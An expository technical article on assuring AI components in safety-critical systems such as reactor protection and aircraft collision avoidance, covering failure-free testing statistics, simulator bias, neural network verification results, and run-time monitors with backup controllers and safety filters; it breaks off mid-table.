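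An unjustified prior can make far less testing seem sufficient. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) asked how many successes would justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. If every value of *p* was equally likely, the answer was 4,602. They then kept only that prior's probabilities for three broad ranges of *p* and assumed the worst within each, which raised the answer to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the first prior spread probability within those ranges, which the assessor might never have meant to specify.

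They also considered what to do after a failure. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than repairing the fault and restarting the test from zero. With the equal-likelihood prior, one failure then raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. With some partial priors, no number of later successes can restore the claim.

### What changes with a trained network

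These formulas don't depend on how a system works internally, so they apply to a frozen neural network as well as to a relay, but their conditions are difficult to meet.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability. To look for faults, engineers can choose the hardest cases they can think of. To estimate reliability, they need to know how often each type of case occurs in service, even if they have tested every type on a list, because the overall failure probability is calculated by multiplying each type's frequency by the probability of failure within that type, then adding the results.

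Suppose a protection network fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary demands but on 1 in 10 demands of an unusual type. If the unusual type makes up 0.1% of demands, the overall probability of failure per demand is about 1.1 in 10,000. If a change at the plant raises that share to 1%, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,000. Reactor protection systems face so few real demands that engineers have little data for estimating how common each type is. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC illustrate the same problem with a fire-detection model that works in one building but may perform differently in a room it was not trained for.

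A long list of repaired faults is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Repairing many of these could improve reliability less than repairing one fault that often causes failures.

A random test is still valid if a trained network gives odd results between test points, as Adelard warned it may, because the formula doesn't require neighbouring inputs to give similar outputs. But the possibility of odd results means engineers have to run the full number of tests, unless they can prove something about all the inputs in between.

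Retraining violates the condition that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the earlier evidence still counts after an update, using the car that had completed 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the original car needed, because the assessor's strong belief in the first design doesn't automatically extend to the second. Even 80% confidence may be hard to justify for a retrained network.

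### Simulated demands

If a reactor protection system faces one real demand every ten years, 30,000 real demands would take 300,000 years. Nearly all the test demands therefore have to be artificial, and most will probably come from a simulator.

Simulators also let engineers concentrate on dangerous cases through importance sampling. Engineers simulate rare, risky situations far more often than they occur in reality, then give each result a proportionally lower weight. Suppose all failures occur in one type of demand, which makes up 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers devote 5,000 of 10,000 simulated tests to this type and see 5 failures. The failure probability for this type is about 1 in 1,000, so the overall probability is about 1 in a million. With ordinary random sampling, 10,000 tests would probably have produced no failures.

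The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the network also fails in a situation that the engineers rarely or never sample, the estimate will probably be too low. Automated searches for failures don't fully solve this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that these searches usually cover a limited part of the region where failures occur. The paper's own estimator has a guaranteed error limit for a finite number of samples, but the limit covers only sampling error, not errors in the simulator.

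Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate of the failure probability into three parts: chance variation in the simulated tests, chance variation in the real tests, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure probabilities in the simulator and in reality. More tests reduce the chance variation but not the bias, so the two kinds of error need different treatment.

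In their illustrative example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree within 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Another 2,000 simulated runs raise this to 91%, and they pass 95% only by switching to a better simulator. They then run 50,000 scenarios on that simulator and estimate a near-miss rate of 2.7% to 3.0%. This range applies to the simulator, and the real rate is less certain because they have checked the simulator against reality only to within 2 percentage points.

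This check works because near misses are common. Failures can be too rare for it. If the real failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, so a simulator that also shows none will match it even if the simulator is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust in a simulator for rare failures must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development.

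Researchers have tried to measure the bias or work around it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between the simulator and the real system. The limit covers every state and holds with a stated probability. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a larger gap raises the upper limit on the real data a safe controller may need for certification, but no amount of data can certify an unsafe controller.

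*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that uses simulators without relying on their accuracy. Before every real trial, a program places imaginary bets against each possible value of the true failure rate, using a bank of simulators to choose the bets. If a value is correct, bets against it cannot be expected to make money, so the program rejects a value with 95% confidence when the winnings reach 20 times the starting stake. Only real results settle the bets, so a bad simulator widens the range of possible failure rates but leaves it valid. In robot tests and synthetic data, the ranges were about 52% narrower than with existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

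However, the method cannot shorten a failure-free test. Under its rules, each success can multiply the winnings from a bet against a failure rate of *p* by at most 1 / (1 − *p*). To reach 20 times the stake against a rate of 1 in 10,000, the program needs at least 30,000 real successes, the same number as in the original formula.

### Whether anyone can put a number on an AI component

A random test of a frozen network gives an upper limit on its failure probability, provided that the conditions hold. The regulators' 2024 statement that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability is therefore too strong if taken literally. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) had already listed conservative Bayesian inference as one approach to making stronger reliability claims for machine learning.

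The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also argue that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance, because the number of internal states multiplies. This is a good objection to testing every state, but the number of states does not appear in the failure-free formula, so 3,000 representative demands provide the same evidence about *p* for a simple system as for a complicated one. Zhao and colleagues argue that evidence from operational testing becomes more important with machine learning, because machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain assurance. This is nearly the opposite of the regulators' conclusion.

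The regulators' position is easier to defend if they mean that nobody has an accepted way to meet the conditions for an AI component in a nuclear plant. Zhao and colleagues concede that finding suitable prior beliefs for self-driving cars and expressing them as probabilities is still an open problem that depends on the case.

The closest recent work to an AI protection system is *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). It covers a classifier that monitors a self-driving car and either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The classifier can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily, much as a protection system can fail to trip or trip spuriously.

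These failures are hard even to count. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary. Records that note a failure but not its type can also make an assessment far too optimistic. In one calculation, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain the original confidence, while one who doesn't would conclude that about a thousandth as many are enough. With weaker prior beliefs, an assessor who knows the type can never regain that confidence.

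Salako and Muhammad recommend using such figures as one part of a wider safety argument, and recalculating them after software updates or changes in conditions. The regulators and the reliability researchers therefore agree more than their statements suggest. For a frozen protection network with a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, it is easy to run about 3,000 test demands, but it is unclear whether anyone can show that they represent real ones. Both groups accept that testing alone is not enough for a controller that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Most of the confidence would have to come from other sources, such as proof over all inputs, accumulated service experience or the equipment around the AI.

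## What mathematical proof can establish before the system runs

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given range, including those between the inputs engineers test. If the requirement doesn't hold, the attempt may find an input that violates it. Unlike an estimate from random tests, the proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in service.

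### A proof about a very small network

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method follows the range of possible values through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent when they can't both be positive.

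Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is below *x*₂, the first ReLU gives 0 and *y* is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds with 0.5 to spare. If the requirement were that *y* stays below 0.9, the same analysis would lead to a counterexample, since *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 give *y* = 1.

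Better limits can make the split unnecessary. For any number *a* between −1 and 1, max(0, *a*) is at most (*a* + 1)/2. Applying this straight-line limit to both ReLUs gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. Most of the best verification programs combine the two ideas. They carry straight-line limits from layer to layer, which is called bound propagation, and where the limits are too loose they split a ReLU into its two cases and try again. Each split also tightens the limits on other ReLUs, and may settle some of them without further splitting.

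Each split can double the number of cases, so the amount of computation grows quickly. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A program can instead divide the range of inputs into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for a controller with five inputs, but for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs the number of boxes has 925 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any puzzle from a famously hard class of logic puzzles into a question about a network, so a method that was fast for every network would solve those puzzles quickly too. They therefore expected any method to be slow in the worst case, but hoped that practical networks would be easier.

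### From a table of advisories to 45 networks

Researchers have most often verified neural networks from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to advise pilots, or steer unmanned aircraft, when another aircraft comes too close. The airliner version advises on climbing and descending. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

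*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* explains how the developers computed the table that originally supplied the system's advice. They divided possible encounters into a grid of states and modelled the probability of moving from each state to any other. A near mid-air collision carried a large penalty, and issuing an advisory carried a small one to discourage needless alerts. An optimisation program then scored every advisory in every state by the expected total of these penalties, counting everything that might happen afterwards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the best score. The search is done offline, but it leaves engineers with hundreds of millions of fixed numbers to inspect.

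*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table of scores used to choose turn advisories. Seven quantities define a state: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The grid has 120 million points. With five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), that makes 600 million scores. Even after the developers reduced the original table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers needed a table under about 120 megabytes.

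Julian and his colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error, preserved only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the best two scores are often close together and a small error can swap them. Giving a heavier penalty to errors that could change the ranking raised the figure to 90–94%. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table. With 30 intruders nearby, the system might have to run it hundreds of times within a second. They solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until vertical separation is lost (nine values), and running only the relevant one.

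In 10 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near mid-air collision was practically the same with the final networks as with the table (1.45 and 1.47 in 10,000). The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. But Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and suggested formal proof as a route to certification.

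### What the Reluplex proofs covered

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote for this purpose, proves a requirement by searching for an input that violates it. It writes the network as a set of equations and gives every quantity a provisional value. Then it repairs, one at a time, the values that break a limit or a ReLU's rule. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs to that ReLU. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the requirement holds. This approach saved a lot of work because, after Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits had often tightened enough to settle all the others.

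The researchers tested ten requirements, some of them on many networks.

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unresolved |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 each | 84 proofs |
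| The network gives consistent advice in a particular region (four requirements) | 1 each | 4 proofs |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Unresolved |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 unresolved questions. The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits.

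The counterexamples had two causes. In the last row, the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. This error had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the fault was in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. After retraining a network, engineers have to repeat the proofs about it as well as the tests.

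### Faster programs and larger networks

Verification programs have improved greatly since 2017. In a yearly competition, the organisers run all the entries on the same questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The questions included the five that Reluplex left unresolved. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of the 186 questions, not counting its start-up time. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each proof about distant intruders, although part of the difference comes from modern graphics processors.

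In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) to 138 million.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Predicted settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
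| Small vision transformers, also for images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The power-grid networks predict generator outputs and voltages from the demand for electricity. α,β-CROWN checked whether small changes in demand could make the predictions break a limit, such as the power a line can carry, by more than a set tolerance. In 62 cases it proved that they could not, and in 6 it found violations.

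A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their designers had removed the easy questions. Some of the VGGNet16 questions, by contrast, concern changes to a single pixel. A claim that a program can verify a network with 138 million parameters therefore means little without the range of inputs covered and the requirement checked. Most controllers have far fewer inputs than an image does, which makes them better candidates for proof.

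Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one incorrect answer or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set of questions in which the designers had hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers treat a claimed proof as correct unless someone produces a counterexample. ACT's answers may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

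Rounding causes subtler errors. In exact arithmetic, the small network above never outputs more than 1, but a computer with limited precision might return 1.0000001. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that its answers were correct. The 2026 competition checked counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still differ between implementations. An engineer can guard against this by requiring a margin much larger than the possible rounding error, such as the 0.5 in the example.

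### Why a proof about one output is not a proof about the plant

Reluplex proved that the ACAS Xu networks advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn prevents a collision. The aircraft may turn too slowly, or the network may change its advice a second later. To rule out collisions, a proof has to include the movement of both aircraft and the whole sequence of advisories.

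A protection system's main output is a single decision, whether to trip. Verification could show that a trained network trips the reactor whenever coolant pressure exceeds 2,385 pounds per square inch, whatever the other sensors read. But if engineers can write the requirement that precisely, a conventional channel with a fixed setpoint can carry it out. The reason to use a network instead would be to recognise dangerous combinations of readings that nobody has managed to write as a rule, and without a rule there is no requirement to verify the network against.

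Even so, a partial proof can greatly reduce the testing. Suppose engineers prove that the network responds correctly in a range of conditions that covers 99% of demands. They can then show that the overall probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000 by showing that it is below 1 in 100 for the remaining 1%. That takes about 300 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. The saving depends on knowing what share of demands falls outside the proven range, which again depends on the operational profile.

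For the airliner version of ACAS X, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did include the flight paths, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Their model combines equations for the aircraft's continuous motion with the separate moments at which the system issues an advisory and the pilot responds. The advisories range from an instruction not to descend to one to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more. For each advisory, the researchers identified a safe region, based on the positions of the two aircraft, and proved that if the intruder is inside it and the pilot follows the advice, no near mid-air collision occurs.

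The team then compared these regions with the advice in the actual table. They proved some parts of the table safe and found counterexamples in others, where the advice fell outside its safe region. Like all such proofs, theirs depends on assumptions about how the aircraft fly. A later study, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games* (2021), relaxed one of these assumptions by treating the two aircraft as players in a game, which allows the intruder to change course.

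Proofs about a table don't automatically apply to a network trained to copy it. The first network Julian and his colleagues trained gave a different advisory than the table did at about 2% of the grid points, and its advisories can also differ from the table's between grid points.

### Reachable sets

The standard way to reason about a whole controlled system is to use its reachable set, which contains all the states the system could enter from given starting states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines *R*(*t*) as the set of states that the system can be in at time *t* after starting from at least one permitted state. The system is safe during a period if no *R*(*t*) in that period contains an unsafe state.

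Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank near a target level. Let *x* be the difference between the actual level and the target, in centimetres. Once a minute, the controller changes the level by −0.5*x*, a rule that a network with two ReLUs can compute exactly. The new difference is *x* − 0.5*x*, or half the old one. If the level starts within 2 cm of the target, it is within 1 cm after one minute and within 0.5 cm after two.

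A careless calculation adds the range of *x* (−2 to 2) to the range of the controller's change (−1 to 1), which suggests that the level could be 3 cm from the target after a minute, and 4.5 cm after two. This ignores the fact that the controller lowers the level only when it is high, just as simple ranges ignored the connection between the two ReLUs. For a complicated plant, such errors can grow at every step until a safe controller looks dangerous.

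Real equipment is also imperfect. If the level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 cm, the controller's correction can be off by up to 0.1 cm each minute. Rounding its commands to the nearest 0.1 cm can add another 0.05 cm, and an inflow that the model leaves out might add 0.3 cm. If these errors total at most *c* per minute, a difference of *x* from the target becomes at most 0.5*x* + *c* a minute later, and in the long run the level stays within 2*c* of the target.

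| Errors that the calculation allows for | Furthest from target after one minute | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| Sensor error | 1.1 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Sensor error and rounding | 1.15 cm | 0.3 cm |
| Sensor error, rounding and extra inflow | 1.45 cm | 0.9 cm |

A proof that the level settles to within 0.5 cm of the target would hold in all but the last row. A weaker claim, that a level starting within 2 cm of the target stays within 2 cm, holds in all four. Checking one step proves this for all time, because every state within 2 cm of the target leads to another such state. (Barrier functions apply the same idea to more complicated boundaries.) But if the extra inflow can reach 1 cm a minute instead of 0.3, the level could be 2.15 cm from the target after the first minute. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but the level could exceed the limit because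 the proof assumed too small an inflow.

Programs can now produce proofs of this kind for small systems. The 2026 competition included 12 questions about standard control tasks with two to six state variables, where a program had to check whether a proposed safe region really kept the system safe. Three programs answered all 12, proving safety in 6 and finding violations in the other 6. Two programs also answered all 80 questions about the stability of a small drone. The model of the drone's motion was itself a trained network that only approximates a real drone, so a proof of stability applies to the approximation. Somebody still has to show how far the real drone can depart from it.

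### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions over their full range of speeds. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

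They worked backwards from every way in which the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other. They calculated where both could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the necessary advisory. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps before giving them to the networks. When the search found a path to a collision, they replayed it without the rounding.

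The attempted proof failed, usually within a minute, because the search found real collisions. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the other aircraft is already moving out of its way, and the network turns that aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

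Bak and Tran did prove safety in a narrower operating envelope, in which the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it applies to the version with rounded inputs, not the original networks. The speeds it covers are also higher than an airliner's normal cruising speed. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found another collision.

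Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulated encounters with changing separation, no collision happened with the aircraft itself flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found the collision at 964 feet per second.

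Julian and his colleagues measured the average risk over simulated realistic encounters, whereas Bak and Tran looked for any collision, however unusual. Bak and Tran's results therefore don't show that the system would make flying more dangerous. A regulator needs both kinds of result, because a system that reduces the average risk can still cause collisions that would not have happened without it. Networks with many proven properties also had these faults, which is strong evidence that proofs about single outputs can't replace an analysis of the whole system.

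### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a framework with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and respond to it. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be an absolute proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

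The world model should include all the effects that matter to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where the model is uncertain, it should, if feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The water tank calculation did this by allowing for any inflow up to 0.3 cm. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this approach.

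The main objection is that even a perfect verifier can't make up for a poor world model or specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety among its research directions, notes that sound models of this kind "remain challenging to construct". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, add that errors in perception carry over into the model. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the model omits the pedestrian, and a plan that would hit that person can still be proved safe. They also argue that a proof about an AI model is useful in practice only if someone connects it to the whole system's requirements.

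Collision avoidance shows why the world model and the specification are both hard to get right. In Bak and Tran's world model, the intruder flies straight, which is too narrow for real traffic. But if the model allows any manoeuvre, a faster intruder that is trying to collide will sometimes succeed, so no controller can pass verification. To make the model useful, people have to decide which physically possible behaviour to exclude. The specification is no easier to write. The 35 counterexamples that Reluplex found were acceptable behaviour, but they violated a requirement that experts had written for a system with only five possible outputs.

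Supporters can reply that every safety argument depends on assumptions, and that a formal proof at least requires engineers to write them down, so that others can challenge them or check them during operation. This is a good reply for physical control systems, because engineers have well-tested equations for the flow of water through a reactor, while nobody has comparable equations for how a chatbot affects its users. The Singapore document makes a similar distinction when it discusses turning what a network has learned into verified code. A physicist could write a program for a rocket-steering method, but not for how they recognise their own mother. The objection still applies to protection systems, because they have to work after something has broken, when a model of the intact plant may be least accurate.

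### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write difficult mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. This removes much of the labour that formal proof used to require. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small, separate program can check every step. For the network at the start of this section, a checkable proof would list the two cases and the limit on *y* in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right.

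AI is also writing verification programs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It answered 3,108 questions in the main part, none incorrectly. That record is impressive, but it comes from testing and doesn't prove that Vibecheck's code is correct. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a program reports that a requirement holds. A fault in the program would then matter much less, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

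Checkable proofs don't remove the other difficulties. A hard question may still involve so many cases that the proof is too long to produce or check. The plant's computer has to run the same network, with the same arithmetic, that the proof describes. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so it would accept a valid proof that assumes the wrong inflow to a tank.

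If AI also writes the specification, the specification may mistakenly include an impossible assumption, such as that pressure is both above 2,500 and below 2,400 pounds per square inch. No state of the plant satisfies this assumption, so any requirement follows from it, and the checker will accept the proof. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that AI-generated specifications are free of such contradictions, that each part traces back to a real requirement, and that the specification agrees with the system's observed behavior. Software can automatically find a contradiction like this one, but noticing a missing requirement takes someone who knows the plant.

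## Monitors and backup controllers that check the AI while it runs

A proof holds only if the plant behaves as the proof assumed, and a test result is reliable only if conditions in service resemble the test. Engineers can also add run-time assurance, which checks the controller's commands or the state of the plant during operation and overrides the controller when a safety condition is about to fail. Because the check is automatic, it can keep up with the controller. It also doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety analysis whenever the controller changes. For example, a retrained neural network can run behind the same monitor as the old one.

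### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade industrial control software safely even if the new software contains errors. They describe a line manager who refused to install an improved manufacturing process because the last change to the control program had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, the factory can try a new controller on the real plant while a trusted one stays ready to take over.

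When the new controller is an AI, the architecture has three parts. The AI controller performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. The backup controller is simpler and better understood. The monitor decides which of them commands the plant, and repeats the same steps many times a minute or a second:

1. The AI controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the plant would be in at the next check if it followed the command.
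3. If the backup controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the AI controller and connects the backup.
5. Once the plant is well away from danger, the monitor may reconnect the AI.

The plant starts in a state from which the backup could keep it safe, and the monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another such state. The backup can therefore take over successfully at any moment, whatever the AI proposes. This assumes that the monitor predicts correctly, the backup works and the sensors are accurate. A single faulty sensor could make the AI, the monitor and the backup fail together (a common-cause failure).

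The AI must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the AI and the monitor on one computer but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. A crash or cyberattack on the AI's side then can't spread to the monitor or the backup. The backup also supplies the command when the AI misses its deadline, which is common because the hardware that runs neural networks is fast on average but has unpredictable delays. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a wheeled rover and on a pendulum that falls over without constant correction. They warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make the controlled system unstable.

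Zheng and colleagues propose an assurance scheme that places Simplex beneath the other kinds of evidence. Testing identifies likely failures and helps set the monitor's thresholds, and formal verification supplies the constraints that the monitor enforces.

### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, usually some way before the plant reaches its limit. Consider a tank whose level must stay below 10 m. An AI controls the inflow, which can raise the level by up to 0.05 m per second. The monitor checks the level every 0.5 seconds, and the backup closes the inlet valve, which takes 4 seconds. To be cautious, engineers assume the full inflow continues until the valve has closed.

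In the worst case, the level passes the switching point just after a check. It then rises for 0.5 seconds before the monitor reacts and for 4 more seconds while the valve closes. The latest safe switching level is therefore

10 − 0.05 × (0.5 + 4) = 9.775 m

If a person who takes 30 seconds to respond replaces the monitor, the calculation becomes 10 − 0.05 × (30 + 4) = 8.3 m. The slower response prevents the AI from using almost another 1.5 m of the tank.

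| Who or what switches | Time to respond | Time to close the valve | Latest switching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.5 s | 4 s | 9.775 m |
| Slower monitor | 5 s | 4 s | 9.55 m |
| Monitor with a slower valve | 0.5 s | 20 s | 8.975 m |
| Person | 30 s | 4 s | 8.3 m |

The valve's closing time accounts for most of the fast monitor's margin. Making the check instant would raise the switching level by only 0.025 m, while halving the closing time would raise it by 0.1 m. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, only half as much water would enter during those 4 seconds, and the switching level could be 9.875 m, but engineers would need evidence that the valve closes that way. If the level sensor can read 0.02 m too low, the switching level must be 0.02 m lower.

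The tank is a simple case because its level stops rising when the inflow stops. A vehicle has momentum, so a crash can become unavoidable while the vehicle is still within every limit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that break no limit, from the *safe set*, the states from which the controller can stay within the limits indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not the safe set. If a car can brake at *b* metres per second squared and is *s* metres from the wall, its highest safe speed is √(2 × *b* × *s*). With *b* = 8 and *s* = 25, that is 20 metres per second, and at 21 braking can no longer prevent the crash.

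For the tank and the car, engineers can write the boundary of the safe set as a formula. For more complicated plants, they can compute the set in advance, but the computation may be too large, or the result may be much smaller than the real safe set, so that the monitor switches to the backup earlier than necessary. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's recovery during operation and switch if the simulated plant breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better for complex plants and changing surroundings, but that the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks.

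Engineers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the tank's monitor reconnected the AI as soon as the level fell to 9.774 m, the AI might raise the level again, and the valve would open and close repeatedly. A *latched* monitor prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the level being below 9 m or a person having investigated.

### Safety filters

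A safety filter changes the AI's command as little as possible to keep the plant safe, which is less drastic than disconnecting the AI because it asked for slightly too much water. Many filters use a barrier function, *h*, which is positive while the plant is inside its limit and zero at the limit. For the tank, *h* = 10 − level, the distance left before the level reaches 10 m.

The filter requires that

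d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* × *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the distance changes, and *a* is a positive constant that an engineer chooses. The condition lets the distance shrink, but ever more slowly as the level gets closer to the limit. Since *h* falls exactly as fast as the level rises, it is the same as

rate of rise ≤ *a* × (10 − level)

If the level is 9.8 m and *a* is 0.1 per second, the level may rise at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 m per second. The filter therefore cuts a requested rise of 0.05 m per second to 0.02 but leaves a request for 0.01 unchanged.

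| Level | Distance to the limit, *h* | Fastest permitted rise | A request for 0.05 m/s becomes |
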